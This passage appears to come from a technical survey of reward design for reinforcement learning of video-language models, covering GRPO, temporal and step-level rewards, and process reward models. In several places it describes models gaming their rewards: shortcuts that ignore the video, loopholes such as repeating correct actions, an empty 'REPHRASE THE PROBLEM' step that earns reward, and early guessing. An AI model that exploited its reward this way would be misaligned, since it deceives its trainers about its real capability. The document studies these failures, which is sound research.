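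They leave out wrong answers because a model that is consistently wrong would otherwise look good. In one of their examples, the question is how many transactions Visa handles in a day. Two earlier models, Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1, chose option A in their reasoning but answered E. Neither used the figure shown at 1:45 in the video, 23,666 transactions per second, or about 2 billion a day.

Their second measure, the Video Attention Score (VAS), uses a language model to rate how much the reasoning appears to rely on the video, based on details such as named objects, actions and their order. The rating runs from 0 to 10 and is rescaled to between 0 and 1. Despite its name, VAS doesn't use the video-language model's attention. The judge isn't given the video, so invented details can raise the score as easily as real ones.

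The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, as percentages.

| Stage | Accuracy | TAC | VAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 51.9 | – | – |
| Untrained, asked to reason first | 47.3 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| After supervised training | 48.9 | 96.8 | 69.7 |
| Then GRPO with answer and format rewards | 52.3 | 76.8 | 61.5 |
| The same, plus the temporal alignment reward | 52.7 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
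| The same, with a consistency gate | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |

GRPO raised accuracy by 3.4 points but cut consistency by 20 points. Multiplying average accuracy by average consistency gives a rough estimate of how often the model was both correct and consistent, and this estimate fell from 47% after supervised training to 40% after GRPO. This is good evidence that answer-only training can damage reasoning that was consistent beforehand.

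In the *GRPO-CARE* experiment, GRPO may have left an existing consistency problem in place rather than caused a new one. Chen and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the untrained model and measured 57.9% consistency. Maaz and colleagues found 55.5% before any training, though on different questions and with a stricter definition of consistency.

The fall in VAS is less certain. The paper reports an overall VAS of 61.5 after GRPO, but its scores of 75.8 on five general benchmarks and 61.5 on six reasoning benchmarks average to 68.0 across all eleven. If those two scores are right, GRPO barely changed VAS, and the temporal alignment reward added about 2 points instead of 8.

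That reward compares the timestamps in the model's reasoning with those in a reference trace, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the video, question and correct answer. A language model extracts claims from both the reasoning and the reference trace, each consisting of a time and a short description. Two claims match if their times are close enough and their descriptions are similar enough, and each reference claim can match only once. The reward is the share of the model's claims that are matched.

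The gate sets this reward to zero if the reasoning and the final answer disagree. A wrong answer with well-placed observations can still earn credit, because the gate doesn't require the answer to be correct. This is the only reward in this section that gives partial credit for a mostly correct attempt. But a response with one matched claim earns as much as one with ten, so the reward does little to encourage citing more evidence.

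Most of the recovery in consistency came from the gate, which added 4.1 points, while the timestamp reward alone added 0.7. Maaz and colleagues also tried a stronger consistency reward, which closed the gap with the supervised model but lowered accuracy, so designers may have to choose between consistency and accuracy.

The untrained model scored 51.9 when it answered without reasoning (first row of the table), so the whole procedure gained only 1.1 points over a direct answer. The trained model scored 2.7 points higher on the reasoning benchmarks and 0.8 points lower on the general ones.

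### Answers that come from the text

A model's reasoning can be fully consistent with its answer even when the answer doesn't depend on the video. In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR* (October 2026), Liang, Ou and colleagues tested whether GRPO makes this more common. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here means an answer reward.

Researchers made a second version of a test set by replacing the key segments of each video with related clips from a video generator that no longer supported the original answer. They kept the question and options but added "None of the above", which became the correct answer. They then measured how often the model chose the original answer on each version. A model that relies on the video should choose it often on the original videos and rarely on the altered ones. During GRPO training, the gap between the two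 rates narrowed.

GRPO could have taught the model to avoid "None of the above", since that answer is probably rarely correct in the training questions. But this can't fully explain the gap, because it widened when Liang and colleagues trained on the same data with their own method.

They then measured how much of the model's confidence came from the video. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is: it is zero when the model is sure of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. They fed the model the correct response one token at a time and averaged the entropy of its predictions, once with the video ($H^v$) and once without it ($H^0$). The entropy gap is

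$$G = H^0 - H^v$$

Suppose the model's uncertainty is 2 bits without the video and 1 bit with it, so the video removes 1 bit. If training lowers these figures to 0.8 and 0.3, the model is more confident, but the video now removes only 0.5 bits.

Both $H^v$ and $G$ fell during GRPO training of Qwen3-VL-8B. Liang and colleagues call this "perceptual uncertainty collapse". They also estimated how much each update would reduce entropy with and without the video. The extra reduction with the video shrank over training. They conclude that GRPO increasingly strengthens guesses based on the text.

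The entropy gap is weaker evidence than the altered videos. It can't be larger than $H^0$, so it tends to shrink whenever the model becomes more confident overall. If the two entropies fell from 2 and 1 bits to 1 and 0.5, the gap would halve, although the video would still remove half of the uncertainty. A falling gap therefore doesn't prove that a smaller share of the confidence comes from the video. Reporting the ratio of the two entropies as well would show whether that share had fallen.

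Their remedy, Bifocal Self-distillation Policy Optimization (BSPO), keeps the answer reward and changes how the advantage is spread over the tokens. It scores each token in two ways:

- To estimate how much the token depends on the video, the trainer shuffles 20% of the frames and measures how far the model's prediction changes. A large change is a good sign.
- To estimate whether the token fits good reasoning, the model compares the correct and wrong rollouts in the group and writes a short principle about what worked. The trainer then measures how far the prediction changes when the model can read that principle. A small change is a good sign.

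If $d_{\text{video}}$ and $d_{\text{principle}}$ are the two changes, each standardised within the rollout, the weight on a token is

$$w = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\text{sign}(A)\,(d_{\text{video}} - d_{\text{principle}})\big)$$

The trainer limits $w$ to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies each token's advantage by it. An advantage of +1.73 can vary from +1.38 to +2.08 across the tokens of a rollout, but never changes sign. In a wrong rollout, the tokens that don't depend on the video and depart from the principle get the strongest penalty.

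Averaged over six video benchmarks and three training runs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.5 before training, 65.5 after GRPO and 68.7 after BSPO. The 4B model scored 61.9 after GRPO and 68.0 after BSPO. Removing either of BSPO's two signals lowered the 8B model's average to 66.7, about the same as DAPO's 66.6, so BSPO's advantage over DAPO depends on both.

BSPO's formula limits it in two ways. It only rescales the advantage, so tied groups still give no training signal. The trainer also standardises the scores within each rollout, so the weights only measure how much each token depends on the video relative to the other tokens in that rollout. A correct response that did not depend on the video at all would still get an average weight of about 1.

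### The dispute over CLEVRER

A model can also use the video but skip the reasoning that a question is meant to test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* with CLEVRER, a dataset of computer-generated videos of simple objects colliding. Its counterfactual questions are about what would happen if one object were removed.

In one video, a green cube keeps a yellow cylinder from hitting a metal sphere. To predict what would happen without the cube, the model has to infer a collision that never occurs in the video. Wu and colleagues call such cases inferential. They call a case observational when the removed object has no effect on the event in question, so the model can report what the video shows. The CLEVRER dataset records every collision, so a program can classify each answer option by checking whether the event it describes is in the record. By this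 method, 74% of the 18,473 training questions were observational.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 1,000 of these questions. The model's accuracy on inferential options fell from 73.9% to 63.1%, while accuracy on observational ones held steady or rose. Their explanation is that describing the original video earns the answer reward on most training questions, so training reinforces that habit even where it gives the wrong answer.

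The fall is easy to miss in the overall score. In the same experiment, the model's accuracy on single-answer counterfactual questions rose from 44.7% to 64.9%, and inferential options made up only 1,224 of the 12,748 options that Wu and colleagues scored. The fall amounts to about 132 inferential options. Wu and colleagues report no error margins.

As a remedy, they first trained a "bias model" on observational questions with the words about removing an object deleted. They then trained the main model with the KL penalty reversed, so that training rewarded moving away from the bias model. Counterfactual accuracy reached 79.1%, compared with 64.9% for GRPO. But accuracy also rose, to 74.3%, when they pulled the main model towards the bias model, which is hard to explain if the bias model represents the habit that causes the problem. The results on MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions,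 fit their explanation better. The main model scored 56.8 when pushed away from the bias model and 52.6 when pulled towards it, barely above the 52.0 for GRPO.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (November 2026) did not find the collapse in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, which mainly studies whether answers depend on the regions a model cites. They trained the same base model with answer and format rewards on 1,500 CLEVRER questions, and accuracy rose on every question type. Per-option accuracy on questions about what caused an event rose from 70% to between 94% and 96%. The model also came to depend more on the video. Blacking out every frame lowered accuracy by 28 points before training and by 47 to 50 points afterwards.

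The two experiments differed in several ways. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and this usually limits how much a model forgets. They also name the KL penalty, the starting point and the prompt as differences. The penalty is an unlikely explanation, because Wu and colleagues used one too, with a coefficient of 0.05. The training questions are a more likely one, because Wu and colleagues used only counterfactual questions, most of which rewarded the shortcut, while Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy mixed all four CLEVRER question types.

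The two results may not conflict. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy report accuracy by CLEVRER's question types, without separating inferential options from observational ones. Wu and colleagues also saw overall counterfactual accuracy rise, and found the fall only after separating them. The November result is good evidence against a general collapse under LoRA, but it could still hide a loss on a tenth of the options. Scoring the LoRA-trained models on Wu and colleagues' inferential options would test this directly.

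### Whether the reward teaches anything about time

A video differs from a set of pictures most clearly in the order of its events. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested whether models use that order. They gave the model each question with eight frames in the right order, with the same frames shuffled, and with no frames.

The first experiment used GRPO to train four models for 1,200 steps. The table shows their accuracy, before and after training, on 105 counterfactual CLEVRER questions with one correct option each.

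| Model | Ordered | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 → 41.9 | 40.0 → 42.9 | 17.1 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 → 35.2 | 20.0 → 22.9 | 4.8 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 63.8 | 67.6 → 66.7 | 16.2 → 31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6 → 30.5 | 10.5 → 30.5 | 18.1 → 23.8 |

All four models improved without seeing any frames, but they started below the 25% that random guessing would score and ended close to it. Always choosing C would score 31.4%. The improvement looks like the text shortcut that Liang and colleagues describe, but the models may have learned little more than to name an option every time. Sadhu and Cooper list formatting among the possible causes.

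Only the 4B model gained a clear advantage from seeing the frames in order. After training, it scored 12.4 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled ones, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 22.0. Across all the models, training mixes and test sets, 38 of 41 such intervals included zero. Frame order may still have mattered in those cases, because the intervals were typically about 10 points wide. Shuffled frames also show the state of each object, which is sometimes enough to work out what happened first.

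A data preparation mistake may have affected the training. Many CLEVRER questions have several correct options, but the conversion program kept only the last one, so the reward treated the other correct answers as wrong. Of the 300 counterfactual questions originally set aside for testing, 195 had more than one correct option.

Training on synthetic videos alone also made the 8B model much worse on real ones. Its score fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on questions about the order of events in web videos, and from 62.1% to 36.9% on a subset of MVBench, a broad test of video understanding. Adding real-video questions to the training reduced these losses to 1.0 and 2.3 points. The 4B model improved on both sets after training on synthetic videos alone. Sadhu and Cooper had no record of how many responses the scoring program could read in this experiment, so some of the loss may come from formatting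 errors rather than wrong answers.

Their second experiment avoided these problems. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with either GRPO or supervised learning, only on questions with one correct option, using three random seeds per method and the same number of updates. On new CLEVRER questions, the base model scored 60.7%, GRPO 67.4% and supervised training 71.3%. GRPO trailed supervised training by 3.9 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.4, and scored lower for every seed. GRPO also gained 2.8 points less from seeing the frames in order, but the interval for that difference included zero.

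On real videos, GRPO appeared to do worse still, trailing the supervised model by 7.9 points on the web-video questions and 4.1 on MVBench. Most of the gap arose because the program could find an answer in only 89.7% of GRPO's responses on the web-video questions and 94.8% on MVBench, compared with at least 99.9% of the supervised model's. On the questions where both gave a readable answer, GRPO was 0.8 points ahead on one set and 0.6 behind on the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Comparing only readable answers can favour a model whose unreadable answers fall mostly on hard questions, so these figures don't prove that the two methods are equal. But accuracy alone would have made a formatting failure look like a failure to understand video.

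On CLEVRER, Sadhu and Cooper found that supervised training beat GRPO, while Chen and colleagues had found GRPO ahead by 4.0 to 6.9 points. Chen and colleagues trained their supervised model to imitate whole reasoning traces written by other models, whereas Sadhu and Cooper trained theirs on the correct answers alone. Sadhu and Cooper also asked for an answer without reasoning and capped responses at 64 tokens, so their comparison tests how well each method teaches the answer but not the quality of the reasoning.

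## Step-level rewards computed from annotations or from the model's own continuations

Rewarding the correct steps in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer requires a score for each step. Some systems get this score from a judge. A program can also compute it, either by comparing the step with evidence that annotators marked in the video, or by having the model continue from the step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

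### Scoring actions against annotated evidence

A program can check an action more easily than a sentence, because an action points to a definite place in the video. Rasheed, Zumri and colleagues (2025), in *Video-CoM*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to inspect videos through three actions. The model first sees up to 32 frames from the whole video. Each frame carries its own number and the number of its segment, a stretch of about 10 to 30 seconds. The model can then:

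- find a segment, which returns up to eight frames from that stretch;
- find a frame, which returns one frame in high resolution;
- zoom, which returns an enlarged region of a frame.

The model receives each result before it chooses its next action, and it has at most five turns. For a question about the prices of two cups of ice in a Korean convenience store, the model chose segment 3, then frame 2475, then a box around a sticker on the freezer door, where it read 700 won for the medium cup and 900 won for the large one.

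The paper's introduction describes graded scores for these actions: temporal IoU for segments, frame recall for frames, and spatial IoU for zooms. Spatial IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The formula in the method section is simpler and gives each action a score $c_i$ of 1 or 0. A segment or frame scores 1 if it is in the annotated set, and a zoom scores 1 if its box has an IoU of at least 0.3 with the annotated box. The reward for a rollout with $N$ actions is

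$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

If the model finds the right segment and frame but zooms in on the wrong sticker, it earns 0.67 for its actions, plus 1 if the answer is correct. The zoom threshold is lenient. A box still passes if it is the right size but off by half its width, or if it contains the whole target but has three times the target's area.

This scoring requires a lot of annotation. For each of 3,000 training questions, Rasheed and colleagues marked every segment and frame that shows the evidence. Evidence such as a price may appear at several moments, and the reward would penalize a valid choice if any were left unmarked. They drew boxes by hand on representative frames and used a tracking model, SAM 2.1, to extend them to the rest. During GRPO, they also used the annotations to select the model's input frames, including at least four from the marked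 range. This ensures that the input contains the evidence, but a new video has no annotations to guide the selection.

The equal weights on answer and actions have a large effect. Suppose a group of eight contains two rollouts of each of these kinds:

| Answer | Actions | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with answer reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All right | 2 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Correct | All wrong | 1 | 0 | +1 |
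| Wrong | All right | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | All wrong | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

Training no longer reinforces correct answers based on the wrong evidence or discourages good searches that end in a wrong answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, the action scores still distinguish better searches from worse ones.

However, the trainer averages the action scores into one number, so if two of three actions are right, training still reinforces or discourages all three together. The step-level version in *DeepSeekMath* instead assigns credit to individual steps.

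Averaging over the actions taken also creates two loopholes, at least in theory. A model that finds the right segment and stops earns 1, while one that also finds the right frame but then zooms badly earns 0.67, so the reward discourages difficult zooms unless the answer depends on them. A model can also raise its average by repeating a right action. One right and one wrong action average 0.5, but repeating the right one two more times raises the average to 0.75. Counting the number and variety of actions per response during training would reveal either behavior.

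### What the action scores added

Rasheed and colleagues compared the supervised model with two GRPO versions, one trained on the answer reward alone and one on the combined reward. They built the 1,000 questions in Video-CoM-Bench the same way as the training questions and had people verify them. In the table, a response is "grounded" if more than 30% of its actions are correct.

| Training | Video-CoM-Bench | Average of five other reasoning benchmarks | Grounded | Correct and grounded |
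|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.0 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 38.1 |
| GRPO, answer reward | 66.7 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, answer and action rewards | 68.7 | 40.5 | 53.8 | 39.2 |

The action reward raised accuracy on Video-CoM-Bench by 2.0 points, or 20 of its 1,000 questions. A score near 68% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But accuracy also rose on each of the other five benchmarks, by 0.3 to 2.9 points, so chance is a less likely explanation.

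The last two columns are less encouraging. Although the reward directly scores correct actions, the share of grounded responses rose by only 2.8 points over answer-only GRPO. If the last column counts responses that pass both tests, subtracting it from the first gives the share of responses that were correct but not grounded: 25.9% after supervised training, 29.1% after answer-only GRPO and 29.5% with the action reward. So the action reward improved accuracy without reducing the share of responses that were correct but relied on the wrong evidence. A reward that adds the two scores can produce this result, since a correct answer keeps its full point even when the response isn't grounded.

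One published example shows the intended improvement on a question about the time displayed on a computer monitor. The answer-only model found the right segment and chose a frame, noted that the monitor was not visible in it, but still answered 7:30. The model trained with action rewards chose an earlier frame and read 7:53.

Seeing the images that the actions return mattered more than the reward for looking in the right place. When Rasheed and colleagues withheld those images in both training and testing, the full method's score on Video-CoM-Bench fell from 68.7 to 60.0.

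### Matching written steps and cited times

Most video-language models reason in sentences and have no actions to check. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-VL*, use rules to compare an image-language model's written reasoning with a reference solution. In their method, StepGRPO, GPT-4 extracts the key steps, mostly variables and equations, from each question's reference solution in advance. They reduce each step to a few essential words and add equivalent wordings, so that "6/3 = 2" also matches "6 divided by 3 equals 2".

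During training, a program finds the share $k$ of key steps that appear in the response. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,k + R_{\text{structure}}$$

The structure reward is 1 if the response contains an image description, a rationale, solution steps and an answer in the right order. A response without an answer receives no reward.

The weights make correct structure worth as much as a correct answer and ten times as much as matching every key step. A wrong but well-structured response that matches every step receives 1.1, while a correct response with the wrong structure and no matches receives 1.0. After a cold start, most responses probably have the right structure, so the small matching term determines how responses rank in groups where every answer is wrong. For example, if two of four wrong responses match three of six key steps and the other two match only two, the rewards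 are 1.05 and 1.03, and the advantages are +1 and −1.

On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, the model scored 61.7 after the cold start, 62.3 after GRPO with an answer reward and 63.5 with the full StepGRPO reward. In a separate ablation, it scored 62.4 with the answer and key-step terms but no structure reward, so matching key steps may have added only 0.1 points by itself. But the cold-start model scored 61.2 in that ablation instead of 61.7, so differences of half a point are hard to interpret. These results are weak support for matching steps, and matching would be harder for video, because "the man picks up the cup" has far more paraphrases than an equation.

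Timestamps are easier to compare than sentences. In *Video Evidence to Reasoning*, Huang, Gao and Wei (2026) have the model list time ranges before it reasons. One part of their reward measures how well these ranges agree with annotated ones, and another measures how much the times in the reasoning overlap with the listed ranges. The overlap part needs no annotation, but it gives full reward to reasoning that repeats a wrong range. They call their training algorithm GRPO, although it learns from which of two responses scored higher, so their results don't test the reward under ordinary GRPO.

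### Estimating the evidence without time labels

Annotating thousands of videos is expensive, so *Reasoning as Intersection* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) estimates which frames matter. Every sampled frame starts with a weight of 0.1. A frame gains 1.0 if its colours differ sharply from those of the previous frame, which suggests a change of scene, and 3.0 if an image-text model ranks it among the most relevant to the question. The frame's share, $P(i)$, is its weight divided by the total weight of all sampled frames.

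The trainer then estimates how closely the response relates to each frame. It compares the model's internal vectors for the words of the response with those for the frame, averages the similarities over the whole response, and converts them into shares $w(i)$ that sum to 1. The consensus-frame reward is

$$R_{\text{frame}} = \sum_i P(i)\,w(i)$$

They multiply it by 3 and add it to rewards for the answer, the format and length, and sensitivity to frame order.

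For example, a video might have 16 sampled frames, of which two are relevant and mark a scene change, two are only relevant, two only mark a scene change and ten are neither. The weights total 17.6, so $P(i)$ is 0.233, 0.176, 0.063 and 0.006 respectively. A response that relates equally to all the frames scores 0.063, and one whose shares match $P$ exactly scores 0.179. The highest score, 0.233, goes to a response that relates only to one of the two frames with the largest weight, which is unhelpful if the answer requires comparing two moments. In practice the shares seem to stay far from this extreme. In one published example, they ranged from 0.088 to 0.152.

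A high score is also weak evidence that the model used a frame, because two vectors can be similar even if removing the frame would leave the answer unchanged. The relevance estimate can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable when the evidence is subtle or spread over many frames, and that they did not evaluate it against human labels.

Their experiments include a useful control. All the models in the table started from the same kind of cold start and saw 16 frames.

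| Rewards | VSI-Bench | VideoMMMU | MMVU | MVBench | TempCompass | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 32.7 | 48.3 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 71.3 | 54.5 |
| With frame-order reward | 31.2 | 46.8 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 71.1 | 53.4 |
| With frame-order reward and equal frame weights | 31.4 | 47.3 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 55.8 |
| With frame-order and consensus-frame rewards | 31.8 | 50.5 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 55.1 |

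If every frame has the same weight, every rollout earns the same frame reward, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group mean. The second and third rows should therefore come from equivalent training, but their scores differ by 2.3 points on MVBench and 2.4 on VideoMME. Unless some other setting changed, two runs with equivalent rewards can differ by this much.

The full method beats both of these rows by at least 2.9 points on VideoMMMU, MMVU and MVBench, slightly more than that variation. On the other three benchmarks, the differences are small and go in both directions. The consensus-frame reward probably helps on some tasks, but measuring how much would require repeated runs.

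### Scoring a step by what follows it

The answer can also supply a score for each step. If the model usually reaches the right answer after writing a step, that step was probably useful. *ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Qwen3-VL-8B. In the cold start, the model learns from 19,000 reasoning traces to put each step between its own tags. GRPO then uses 1,250 questions with four rollouts each.

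For every step $i$ in a rollout, the model receives the question, the video and the reasoning up to and including that step, and writes $M = 4$ new continuations. A program compares their answers with the reference. The step score and the process reward are

$$c_i = \frac{\text{continuations with the right answer}}{M}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, up to a maximum of six. Suppose a rollout has four steps, and one, two, three and three of their four continuations succeed. The step scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so the process reward is 0.5625. The rollout can earn this even if its own final answer is wrong.

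Wu, Han and colleagues add a small bonus for using more than the minimum number of steps:

$$B(K) = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{K - K_{\min}}{K_{\max} - K_{\min}}}$$

The square root makes each extra step add less to the bonus than the one before, and the bonus stops growing at six steps. With a minimum of two steps, the four-step rollout would receive a bonus of $0.71\alpha$. Such limits matter because rewarding all the text before the first error can lead a model to inflate the number of steps, as *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports for text-only mathematics.

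A gate then checks the answer and the process separately:

$$\bar{R}_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -B(K) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{proc}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{proc}} & \text{if } R_{\text{proc}} \ge 0.5 \\ -B(K) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a response in the correct format, the total reward is

$$r = F + B(K) + w\,\bar{R}_{\text{acc}} + (1 - w)\,\bar{R}_{\text{proc}}$$

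where $F$, the format level, is the format reward plus a constant, and $w$ is the weight on the answer check. A response in the wrong format gets 0.

If both checks fail, the two weighted penalties add up to $-B(K)$, because the weights sum to 1. They cancel the bonus exactly:

$$r = F + B(K) - w\,B(K) - (1 - w)\,B(K) = F$$

A model therefore gains nothing by adding steps to a response that fails both checks. The penalty never lowers a reward below the format level, so it only removes the bonus. In the version that uses only the process reward ($w = 0$), the example rollout passes its check and earns 0.5625 and the full bonus on top of the format level, whether or not its answer is correct.

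### Noise and ties at the threshold

The example rollout passes the threshold with nine successes out of 16. It would still pass with eight, but with seven its process reward would drop from 0.44 to zero and it would lose its bonus. Falling below the threshold by chance is fairly likely with four continuations per step. If the true success rates are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, a fresh set of 16 continuations would contain seven or fewer successes 20% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about step scores in general, and treats them as counts from a small sample instead of exact probabilities.

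The threshold also removes partial credit on hard questions. Suppose the four rollouts in a group have process scores of 0.44, 0.31, 0.25 and 0.06. All fall below 0.5, so under the process-only reward they get the same total if their format rewards are equal, even though the first was closer to a solution than the others. A lower threshold would keep this difference, but it would also reward more steps that rarely lead to the right answer.

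### What the continuations cost and gained

Four rollouts with six steps each and four continuations per step require up to 96 continuations per question, in addition to the four rollouts. Each continuation starts partway through a response, so it takes less compute than a full rollout, but the total compute is still many times that of answer-only GRPO. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that in text-only mathematics, eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 GPU-hours. That is about ten GPU-seconds per continuation.

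The table shows the accuracy of each version of *ProcessThinker*. The three GRPO versions share the same cold start.

| Model | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.89 | 65.60 | 25.20 | 71.50 | 56.30 |
| Cold start only | 58.78 | 64.48 | 23.57 | 68.50 | 53.83 |
| Answer-only | 60.78 | 67.36 | 27.86 | 74.20 | 57.55 |
| Answer and process mixed | 61.67 | 67.52 | 27.86 | 74.60 | 57.91 |
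| Process-only | 63.33 | 68.48 | 31.67 | 75.40 | 59.72 |

The process-only version scored higher than the answer-only version on all four benchmarks, by an average of 2.17 points. VideoMathQA accounts for nearly half of that gain. The mixed version gained only 0.36 points over answer-only training, which is surprising if the process reward is as helpful as it appears in the last row. Wu, Han and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error margins. The gains of 1.1 and 1.2 points on MMVU and LongVideoBench are smaller than the differences between equivalent runs in the consensus-frame experiment.

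The comparison also isn't matched for compute. A designer could use the compute for the continuations to sample larger groups instead, which would reduce ties without a process reward. If the model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, a group of four ties 32% of the time and a group of 16 ties 1% of the time. An answer-only run with the same total compute would show whether scoring the steps works better than sampling more answers.

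### A denser answer reward

The name "process-only" is misleading because the program still compares every continuation with the reference answer and drops only the direct check on the rollout's own answer. This version gives more detailed feedback than an ordinary answer reward but doesn't check whether any step is true. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that answer-only GRPO already provides a limited form of this feedback. When several rollouts in a group begin with the same text, the update to that text depends on how often those rollouts succeeded. Continuations provide similar information for every step, though *ProcessThinker* then averages it into one reward for the whole rollout.

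A false step can score well. In the bookshelf example, the guess that bathroom sinks are usually on the left would earn a high score if it made the model choose C more often. *Beyond the First Error* points out that a mistaken step can also get credit when a continuation corrects the mistake. A true step can score badly if the model can't use it to reach the answer. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the success rate measures the continuing model's potential to reach the answer from that point, rather than whether the step is correct.

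Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared sources of step labels for text-only mathematics in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models on different kinds of labels and tested whether the models could find the first error in a solution. The F1 score is high only if a model both finds errors and accepts correct solutions. It was 40.1 with labels from continuations, 46.5 with a judge's labels on the same 860,000 samples, and 56.5 with human labels on only 264,000 samples.

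The gap was wider on solutions with a correct answer but a mistaken step. A model trained on a public set of continuation labels found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. An answer reward misses these errors, so continuation scores seem to be weakest where a step-level reward is most needed. These figures are for reward models trained on continuation labels, whereas *ProcessThinker* uses the continuations' success rates directly, but both methods depend on those rates.

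### Whether an early guess would score well

Continuation scores might also train the model to state its answer first and justify it afterwards. This is an inference from the formulas, since Wu, Han and colleagues don't report where in the reasoning their model commits to an answer.

Suppose the model guesses the answer in the first step and its continuations keep that guess. Every step then scores close to 0 if the guess is wrong and close to 1 if it is right, even if the later steps add nothing. A correct guess therefore gets a higher average reward than careful reasoning that reaches the same answer through steps scoring 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625.

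Without the threshold, this advantage would disappear on average, because wrong guesses lose as much as right ones gain. The continuations come from the same model that wrote the rollout, so the model's chance of success can rise or fall between steps but stays the same on average. The expected process score is then roughly the model's chance of answering correctly, and guessing first is worthwhile only if it is at least as accurate as reasoning first.

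The threshold changes this. Suppose careful reasoning answers a question correctly half the time, and only the last of four steps determines whether the answer is right. The step scores are then either 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.625, or 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.375. The second average falls below the threshold and earns nothing, so careful reasoning earns 0.31 on average. An early guess that is right only 40% of the time earns an average of 0.40. Leaving aside the step bonus and sampling noise, the reward would favour the less accurate approach.

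Experiments with text models make the concern plausible. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scored each step by how often a separate model solved the problem when continuing from it. The model in training learned to open its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", an empty step that still earned a positive reward because the other model could often solve the problem from there. In supervised training, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traces written with the answer visible were more likely to state the answer early, and that models trained on them scored worse.

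Setlur and colleagues recommend rewarding the change in the success rate from one step to the next. In the four-step example, the last step would get a reward of 0 instead of 0.75, because it didn't change the success rate. Simply substituting this reward in *ProcessThinker* wouldn't work, because the changes over a rollout add up to the final success rate minus the starting one. All the rollouts in a group share the same starting rate, so GRPO would cancel it, leaving something close to an ordinary answer reward. Setlur and colleagues show that even with separate credit for each step, changes measured with the model's own continuations give the same update as the answer reward.

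They therefore measure the changes with a different model, which must be able to succeed from some steps but not all of them. In their mathematics experiments, this method raised accuracy by more than 6 points over outcome rewards, and a model with 2 billion parameters worked best for scoring the steps of a model with 9 billion. For video, the second model would also have to process the frames, which would require more computation.

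A less demanding precaution is to track how early the model commits to its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) cut reasoning short at several points, force an answer at each, and treat unusually early success as a warning sign of reward hacking. *ProcessThinker* rewards nearly the same quantity, so designers using continuation scores should check whether a rising process reward reflects better steps or earlier guesses.

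## Step-level rewards from a judge, and how models exploit them

A judge can check an ordinary sentence, such as "the man puts the cup back on the shelf", by comparing it with the video. A continuation score measures whether a step leads to the right answer, and an annotation covers only the evidence that someone marked, so neither can check such a sentence. The judge needs steps that a program can separate, some record of the video to check them against, and a scale for its scores.

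### Separating and grading the steps

Free-form reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps, since one sentence may both describe a frame and draw a conclusion from it. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained image-language models to write each step as a name, a thought and a reflection that ties the step back to the image, with special markers between steps. They taught this format by fine-tuning on 300,000 examples written by GPT-4o, because prompting for it gave unstable results.

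Their judge is a process reward model with 38 billion parameters. Half of its 200,000 training samples were labeled using 16 continuations per step. For the other half, GPT-4o rated each step good, neutral or bad. A neutral step counted as correct if the final answer was right and incorrect otherwise, so the answer still influenced step labels. On new questions, the judge agreed with labels of this kind for 87.3% of steps.

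They then ran GRPO on a LLaVA-NeXT model for 100 steps, once with an answer reward and once with rewards from the judge. Averaged over three image benchmarks, the model scored 57.8 before GRPO, 61.2 with the answer reward and 63.0 with the judge's rewards. Training with the judge gave the higher score on all three benchmarks, by 1.2 to 2.3 points, though the comparison has no error margins.

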